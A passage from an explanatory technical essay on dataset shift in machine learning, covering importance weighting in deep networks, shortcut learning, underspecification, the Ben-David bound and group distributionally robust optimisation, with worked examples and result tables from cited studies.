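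A little arithmetic explains why. Let the margin z be the amount by which the logit of the right class exceeds the other logit. For a large margin the usual loss is close to exp(−z), and

256 × exp(−z) = exp(−(z − 5.5))

A weight of 256 is thus equivalent to moving the margin by 5.5. The margins keep growing even after the network fits every training example, for the reason Guo and colleagues gave for overconfidence, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, its boundary ends up where it leaves the widest gap between them. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and copies of a point do not move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades.

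Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the importance weights' effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so limits the margins. They were uneasy about this because the weights' influence then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Discarding examples from one class did change the network's predictions. The effect of the weights can also take a long time to fade. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers typically stop after three or four, so the weights may still have some effect in a short fine-tuning run.

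Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the problem to the loss's exponential tail and replaced it with a polynomial one, such as 1/z. Suppose two examples with weights of 256 and 1 compete for margin. Training balances them when their weighted losses have equal slopes. With the exponential loss, the heavier example's margin is larger by a fixed 5.5. With 1/z, the condition is 256/z₁² = 1/z₂², so its margin is 16 times as large, however large the margins grow.

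Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on a set of photographs with ten cats for every dog, and on portraits in which some combinations of hair colour and gender were rare. The test sets were balanced, and the networks were trained until they fitted every training example. The weighted polynomial loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Stopping the training early also helped with either loss, but exaggerated weights gave the best results. In the linear case they analysed, an imbalance of 10 to 1 calls for a weight of about 10³ rather than 10. A loss with such weights no longer estimates the test risk, so the identity that motivated importance weighting does not justify them.

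Applying importance weights to images is also circular. Estimating a density ratio from raw pixels is impractical, so developers need a trained network to extract useful features, but they need the weights to train that network. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) proposed alternating between estimating the weights and training the network. For each small batch, the method uses the current network to compute features or losses, finds weights that match the training batch to a few examples from the test distribution, and updates the network with those weights.

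Better features improved accuracy greatly in their experiments with wrong labels, a kind of concept shift. They mislabelled 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images and supplied 1,000 correctly labelled images. Kernel mean matching on raw images reached 44% accuracy. Matching losses from a network trained beforehand reached 76%, and alternating reached 80%.

Fang and colleagues' experiment on label shift is less encouraging. In a set of clothing images, two of the ten classes were 100 or 200 times rarer in training than the others, and the test set was balanced. Because they had created the imbalance, they could also use the exact weights.

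| Accuracy | 100 times rarer | 200 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Exact weights | 83.3% | 80.2% |
| Alternating method | 84.0% | 81.4% |

The standard deviations over five runs were between 1 and 2 points, so even perfect knowledge of the ratio made little difference.

### Whether a flexible model needs weights

None of these experiments tested covariate shift in the narrow sense. Class weights change the ideal prediction wherever classes overlap, as in the scan example when the disease became rarer. A covariate-shift weight w(x) multiplies the loss for every label at x by the same amount, so it does not change the ideal prediction there. A flexible network that ignores such weights is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

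Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turned this point into a theorem. For a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood has a test risk that exceeds the best possible one by at most about

Tr(I_test I_train⁻¹) / n

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fisher information matrices I_train and I_test measure how precisely inputs from each distribution would determine the parameters. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor, and the result does not require a bounded density ratio.

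The normal example shows how much weighting can increase the excess risk. Suppose the true relation is a straight line plus noise, and the model is a straight line. With training inputs from N(0, 1) and test inputs from N(m, 1), the trace is 2 + m², so a shift of m = 2 raises it from 2 to 6 and triples the excess risk. For weighted least squares, the same large-sample calculation gives exp(m²)(2 + m²), which is about 55 times as large at m = 2. Weighting reduces the effective sample size by exactly the factor exp(m²), and it has no benefit here because there is no bias to remove.

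Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are approximately well specified, which would make weighting unnecessary for them. I think this goes further than the theorem allows, because the theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the training data determine every parameter. A network with more parameters than examples has many settings that fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere. Even if one of these settings matches p(y|x) at the test inputs, training may not find it. Ge and colleagues also cite a result in which unweighted training is provably suboptimal for kernel methods, which are also very flexible. They prove that weighted likelihood is optimal under certain worst-case kinds of misspecification if the ratio is bounded.

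### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly stopped weighting raw inputs. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first use the training labels to learn a short summary of each input, then estimate the ratio for the summaries with a classifier that distinguishes training from test data, and finally train a weighted predictor on the summaries. This keeps shifts unrelated to the label from reducing the effective share. If only one of the 20 shifted inputs in the earlier example affects the label, weighting by that input alone leaves an effective share of 78% instead of 0.7%.

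Their bounds on the excess risk show a similar gain. With p inputs, the bound shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+p)), where β measures how smooth the functions being estimated are. Using a summary of length d replaces p with d in the exponent. For β = 2 and 100 inputs, halving the bound takes 2⁵² times as much data, compared with about 23 times as much for a summary of length 5. In experiments on six datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants. The faster rate holds only if the summary keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the label. A summary learned from training labels can easily miss a feature that rarely matters in the training data but often matters in use.

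Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) speed up the alternating method in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*. In each batch, they typically make one small correction to the previous weights instead of recalculating them in full. They also allow other measures of mismatch, including those behind KLIEP and least-squares fitting. Their method still requires a small labelled sample from the test distribution, which many developers facing covariate shift do not have.

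*TILT* (2026) avoids the ratio. It fits the sum of two functions, f + b, to the labelled training data, while penalising b for being large on unlabelled test inputs. This lets b correct the errors of f where training inputs are common and test inputs are rare, but keeps b small where test inputs are common, so f must fit the labels there by itself. Developers then discard b and use f. The method improved on unweighted training in a test with shifted images, but like the others it needs labelled examples near the test inputs.

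Even when the weights don't affect a network's training, they are still useful for evaluating it. Sugiyama and colleagues' proof holds for any training method, so weighted losses on held-back data still estimate the risk in use. Wang and colleagues used weighted validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to adjust prediction sets. A developer can also compute the effective sample size before training. If it is 67 out of 10,000 patients, a weighted error rate is about as precise as one measured on 67 patients.

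## Why accuracy falls when inputs change

Trained networks often lose more accuracy under dataset shift than the difficulty of the new inputs explains, mainly because the training loss measures performance only on the training inputs.

### Inputs outside the training data

Networks that fit the training data equally well can disagree on other inputs. Their predictions on those inputs depend on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training procedure.

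A simple X-ray classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results to get a logit for "ill". Suppose 100 pixels in one corner are 0 (black) in every training image. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so training never moves these 100 weights from their random starting values. If the starting values are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1. When a second hospital prints a white marker in that corner, it sets all 100 pixels to 1 and adds this sum to every patient's logit. For a patient with a logit of 0.5, or a 62% probability of illness, the marker changes the prediction to "healthy" in 31% of training runs.

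L2 regularisation would shrink the unused weights towards zero and so remove this particular error. But zero is only the developer's guess at the right value, since the training images contain no evidence about what a white corner means.

### Shortcuts

A network can also fail on inputs that look familiar if it relies on a cue that predicts the label only in the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning and the cue a spurious feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a feature as spurious if its distribution given the label differs between training and test data, and as core if that distribution stays the same.

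Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cows from camels, trained on photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the two animals are equally common, and the background indicates the right animal in 95% of the training photographs but only 50% of those the network classifies in use. The shape the network detects indicates the right animal in 90% of both sets. If the two cues err independently, the results are as follows, where loss is the average negative log-likelihood.

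| Cues the network uses | Training accuracy | Training loss | Accuracy in use | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 |
| Background only | 95% | 0.20 | 50% | 1.52 |
| Both | 95% | 0.12 | 50% | 0.79 |

Using both cues gives the lowest training loss, but it doesn't protect the network from the shift. Bayes' rule adds the log odds of the cues, which are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the shape. When the two conflict, the background outweighs the shape, so the network predicts the same animal as one that ignores shape. Its average confidence falls from 95% to 84%, so users get little warning that half of its predictions are now wrong. Testing on held-back photographs from the original collection would not reveal the problem, because the shape-only network is less accurate on them.

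When a photograph shows a cow's shape on sand, the probability of a cow is 32% in the training data and 90% in use. Because this probability changes, the shift is not covariate shift in the narrow sense. Importance weights that depend only on the input would leave the 32% unchanged.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the strength of such a shortcut. Colour agreed with the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the test data. A classifier that used only shape stayed about 85% accurate throughout. As p rose to 0.98, the accuracy of a classifier trained in the ordinary way rose to nearly 99% on the training data and fell to 14% on the test data. A classifier that used only colour would have scored 2% on the test data, so the ordinary classifier still made some use of shape.

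Medical images contain similar cues. In one dataset that Stanford HAI describes, images of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph does not show, so even the best possible classifier for the training data would use them. Removing one cue may not be enough, since *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) finds that real images commonly contain multiple shortcuts.

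### Underspecification

Suppose instead that shape fully determined the label, and that the background also predicted it correctly in every training photograph. A rule based on either cue would then have zero training error, and the data would give no reason to prefer one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently from one another under shift.

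Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which each infected person remains infectious for D days and, early in the epidemic, infects β others per day. Early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The peak share of the population infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is 6% for the first pair and 30% for the second. The modeller's forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happens to start.

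To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on ImageNet photographs with strong artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

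| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do better on pixelated ones. But all 50 copies did badly, and the spread between them was small compared with the average drop of 56 points, so the choice of seed explains little of the loss. Underspecification could explain more of it, because changing the seed explores only a few of the networks that fit the data equally well.

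The seed can also determine how much a network relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The networks were about equally accurate. The researchers then measured whether each network rated sentences about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to sentences about a man or a woman. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks.

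In another test, D'Amour and colleagues took ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning, and compared the calibration of two of them. Calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth type. A developer who checked calibration only on the familiar cameras would have missed this difference.

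### The Ben-David bound

How bad can the error become? Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound for problems with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

ε_test(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½d + 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

- ε_train(h) and ε_test(h) are the error rates of h on fresh data from the training and test distributions.
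- d is a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. For any two classifiers in H, one can compare how often they disagree on training inputs and on test inputs. The largest such difference is ½d. Developers can estimate it without test labels.
- The square-root term allows for the error in estimating d from m unlabelled inputs from each distribution. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way.
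- λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on test inputs. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on training inputs. On training inputs, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors.

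For the cows and camels, let H contain only the shape rule and the background rule. They disagree on 14% of photographs in training and 50% in use, so ½d = 0.36. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, so λ = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With unlimited unlabelled data the square-root term vanishes, and the bound is 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.61 for the background rule and 0.66 for the shape rule. Their actual test errors are 0.50 and 0.10. The bound holds for both rules, but it is lower for the rule with the higher test error. This happens whenever a shortcut improves training accuracy, because only the first term depends on the choice of h.

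The bound guarantees a low test error if the training error, d and λ are all small, and it doesn't require p(y|x) to stay the same. However, a large d does not imply that accuracy will fall, and estimating λ requires labelled test data. The square-root term is also very large for flexible models. With V = 1,000, a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, it is 0.68, which exceeds the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss, and large networks have much higher VC dimensions.

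The definition of d nevertheless describes underspecification well, because d measures how much more two classifiers can disagree after the shift. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of ImageNet photographs from the classes the two datasets share, and on 51% of ObjectNet photographs.

### Measured drops

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000. All the new images belong to the original classes.

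| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Accuracy on the new test images was 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet and 3% to 15% lower for CIFAR-10. The margin of error was about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop. Recht and colleagues also found evidence against the explanation that a decade of tuning had fitted the networks to the particular images in the old test sets. If it had, later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old ImageNet test set came with 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images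 were slightly harder, and they could almost reproduce the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

If accuracy falls 11 points on a careful copy of a test set, it might fall further when the place or time changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In some, the test data come from sources absent from the training data, such as new hospitals or wildlife cameras. In others, the sources are the same but their proportions change, and the main measure is accuracy on the worst group. On one dataset, where the task is to classify land use in satellite images, a standard network was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% from Africa. Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so WILDS does not show how often real shifts cause such a drop. They also list datasets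 without a substantial drop, including reviews from new users and driving scenes from new locations.

Camelyon17, the clinical dataset in WILDS, contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The test images come from a hospital with different staining and imaging methods. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained many networks on this dataset. Among networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 95% down to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. Strongly varying the training images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

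Newer models start from much larger datasets, which the BiT results suggest helps, but this has not removed shortcuts. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that models that score answers to questions about images had learned to judge many answers from the text alone. Their accuracy averaged 68.1% over six shifted tests, and a correction aimed at this shortcut raised it to 78.5%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples with misleading cues. Their accuracy rose even on types of cue missing from the fine-tuning data, but it fell on ordinary examples, perhaps because the models had been using shortcuts there. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), a form of worst-case training outperformed ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs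 with altered backgrounds.

### Accuracy before and after shift

Recht and colleagues' networks kept almost the same ranking on the new images. Miller and colleagues tested how general this pattern is with over 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large networks. They applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to each model's accuracy on the shifted data and on held-back data from the training distribution, then plotted the first against the second. The points often lay very close to a straight line. R², the share of the variance that the line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of training data changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

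The Ben-David bound can't explain this. It allows accuracy to differ by up to a certain amount, but it does not predict that models will all fall short by a regular amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the input be yμ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of k dimensions. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ has length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit accuracy is θ·μ/σ. Suppose the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the noise by γ. Then

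Φ⁻¹(acc_test) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_train) + β θ·Δ / (γσ)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is of order 1/√k and nearly vanishes. This leaves a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% fall to 82%, 88% and 95%.

The pattern has exceptions. Results on Camelyon17 followed no clear line. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44 for noise that was independent in every pixel and 0.93 for noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images. Pretraining sometimes changed the relation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual line, but those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different one. Networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the new test set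 than the line predicts.

If improving accuracy on unshifted data reliably improves accuracy under shift, special methods for handling shift may be unnecessary. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) seemed to confirm this. Across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as methods designed to generalise to new data sources.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

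Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such results reflect the choice of test data. Because a shortcut raises accuracy in training but lowers it in use, models with higher training accuracy should not reliably do better after the shift in a test that exposes shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such spurious features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined do show the line, so they consider these datasets the wrong tests for exposing shortcuts.

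Miller and colleagues' derivation supports the argument. It assumes that the shift Δ is unrelated to the classifier θ. When the classifier has learned a shortcut, θ has a large component in the direction that changes, so the last term no longer vanishes.

Harmful shortcuts may be present even in benchmarks where models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better after a shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched test sets for groups of images on which those models do worse. They trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 over the full test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. Networks that were better overall did worse on patients with certain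 conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

Since the method looks for negative correlations, it could find some by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of networks and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that networks most often misclassified showed almost no correlation, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. A correlation of −0.60 does not measure how much accuracy is lost. Accuracy on the full test set still rises, so the better networks must gain more correct answers on the other 16,000 images than they lose on the 55,000 selected ones. The harmful subset was about half of the test set for online comments, but only 6% of a test set of sketches.

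*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark built around shortcuts often do poorly on another. It advises developers to use the benchmark that most resembles their own problem. For medical classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing in the clinical setting and patient population in which doctors will use them.

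## Training for the worst case within a set of distributions

Importance weighting requires a sample of the test inputs, or at least their distribution. Often developers have only a rough idea of how the data might change. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), they express that idea as a set 𝒬 of possible test distributions, called the uncertainty set, and minimise the highest expected loss over the set:

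min_θ max_{Q in 𝒬} E_Q[L(y, f(x, θ))]

If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. Suppose instead the data consist of two groups, making up 95% and 5% of the training examples, and the developer can choose between two models.

| Model | Loss on common group | Loss on rare group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.145 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.205 | 0.3 |

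A has the lower average loss, and B has the lower worst-group loss. If the rare group's share in use is s, A's expected loss is 0.1 + 0.9s and B's is 0.2 + 0.1s, so B is better once s exceeds 12.5%. If the share stays at 5%, B's average loss is 0.06 higher than A's.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

A divergence ball contains every distribution q whose density ratio to the training distribution p, r = q/p, satisfies E_p[g(r)] ≤ δ. Here g is a convex function with g(1) = 0, such as (r − 1)², and δ sets the size of the ball. On a training sample, r becomes a weight on each example, so the ball covers only reweighted versions of the existing data and, like importance weighting, can't add kinds of patient that the data lack.

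A Wasserstein ball contains the distributions reachable by moving the training examples a limited average distance. Suppose a classifier gets every example right, with 10% of them at a distance of 0.5 from its boundary and the rest at a distance of 2. If the average movement can be at most 0.1, then in the worst case the nearest 10% cross the boundary, which uses up 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to move another 2.5% of all examples across from farther away. The error rate is then 12.5%. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) cites earlier work that reduces the calculation to allocating a limited amount of movement in this way.

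Wasserstein balls include distributions with inputs absent from the training data, but they are harder to use with networks. According to *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025), the exact problem is intractable for deep networks, so developers replace the fixed limit on distance with a penalty. The guarantee also covers only distributions inside the ball. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the necessary radius that shrinks like N^(−1/q) with N training examples, where q grows with the size of the problem. For q = 20, halving this bound takes about a million times as much data.

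The third option is to divide the training data into known groups and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of them. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. For the cows and camels, the groups would be the four combinations of animal and background. The classifier that used both cues had the lowest average training loss, 0.12 against 0.33 for shape alone. But its loss is 1.54 on animals against the unusual background, where the shape-only classifier's loss is still 0.33, so the shape-only classifier has the lower worst-group loss.

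### Divergence balls and the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that divergence balls are of little use when the aim is a low error rate. Every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, so the worst case simply puts more weight on the errors. For a classifier with error rate e and g(r) = (r − 1)², the worst-case error rate is

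e + √(δe(1 − e))

up to a maximum of 1. With δ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 31%, and one of 20% becomes 48%. Because the worst-case rate rises with e until it reaches 1, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case one.

Training networks on a smooth loss rather than the error rate doesn't help much. For two-class problems, Hu and colleagues show that a solution of the divergence-ball problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives more influence to examples with high losses, including mislabelled ones.

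Their remedy is to give all the examples in a group the same weight. Two classifiers with equal error rates can then have different worst-case rates, because one may concentrate its errors in a single group. They tested this with linear models, including one for a dataset of letters in which the shares of the subcategories could change. Under the worst such change, the grouped version had the lowest error rate, at 43.0%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary training and 60.1% for the divergence ball. Without any change, the grouped version's error rate was 34.2%, almost twice the 17.5% for ordinary training, and the rate for the divergence ball was 28.0%.

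### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the grouped version practical for large networks. Every training example needs a group label, but inputs in use do not. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update of the group weights in the form used here:

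1. Give each group a starting weight q_g, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Compute each group's average loss R_g under the current network. In practice, a small batch of examples provides an estimate.
3. Multiply each q_g by exp(νR_g), where ν is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the network's parameters by a small step that reduces Σ q_g R_g.
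5. Repeat from step 2.

If the groups start with equal weights and ν = 0.01, 100 rounds at model A's losses would raise the rare group's weight from 0.5 to 0.71. As training reduces that group's loss, its weight grows more slowly. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found unstable. They prove that if the loss is convex, the gradual version approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof does not apply to it. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

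### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men appear in 1,387 of its 162,770 training images. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group for ResNet-50 networks.

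| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both methods classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. When every group's loss is close to zero, so are the average and the maximum, and DRO has little left to improve. The networks had fitted the few training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

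Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so it must make errors on some examples. On Waterbirds with a strong L2 penalty, training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO. Group DRO lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 94.6% to 91.8% on CelebA with early stopping.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The added term is ten times larger for a group of 56 images than for a group of 5,600. This adjustment raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

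Sampling every group equally often is a simpler alternative. With a wider search over settings, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 83.3% in CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO, so balancing the groups accounts for most of the improvement on these datasets. On MultiNLI, where a BERT model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling scored 64.8%, ordinary training 66.4% and group DRO 77.7%.

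### Reweighting and large networks

Zhai and colleagues explain why DRO can give results so close to those of ordinary training. Their theory covers any method that reweights the training examples, even if the weights change during training, as long as the weights settle at positive values.

For a linear model with squared loss, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, however the example is weighted. Training can therefore change the parameters only by adding combinations of the n training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all n labels. The example weights change the path training takes to that solution, but not the solution it reaches. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in their parameters, so the result holds approximately for them too.

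An L2 penalty changes the solution only if it noticeably worsens the fit. If the penalised network's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of an ordinary network by at most about √ε. This agrees with the CelebA results, where group DRO improved on ordinary training only when regularisation kept training accuracy below 100%.

The theorems assume linear or very wide networks and unlimited training time. The Waterbirds results with standard regularisation don't fit them well, since group DRO was 17 points better even though both networks had perfect training accuracy. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but argue that these methods don't significantly improve results in real applications, including the WILDS datasets.

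### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, question whether the whole network needs robust training. A network they trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

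Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps all of the trained network except its last layer. They fit a new last layer, in effect a logistic regression on the network's features, to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table compares worst-group accuracies, including those on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

| Method | Examples with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
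|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new last layer does about as well as group DRO on three datasets but three points worse on MultiNLI. Ordinary training scores 74.9% on Waterbirds here but 60.0% in the earlier table, so the size of any improvement depends heavily on the baseline.

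The method can't recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could not accurately tell cars from trucks using the network's features.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that last-layer retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out set had the same imbalance as the training set. The benefit therefore seems to come from the balanced data, which someone has to collect and label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which proposes a rival method, adds that a handful of examples may not represent a rare group well, and that groups shrink quickly as shortcuts are added. With two classes and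 five yes-or-no cues there are 64 groups, so a dataset the size of Waterbirds would have only about 75 images per group, even if the groups were equal in size.

Some groupings need no manual labels. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training prompts by difficulty during training. This directs training towards hard prompts, but it would not reveal a shortcut that makes prompts look easy.

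### Data from outside the set

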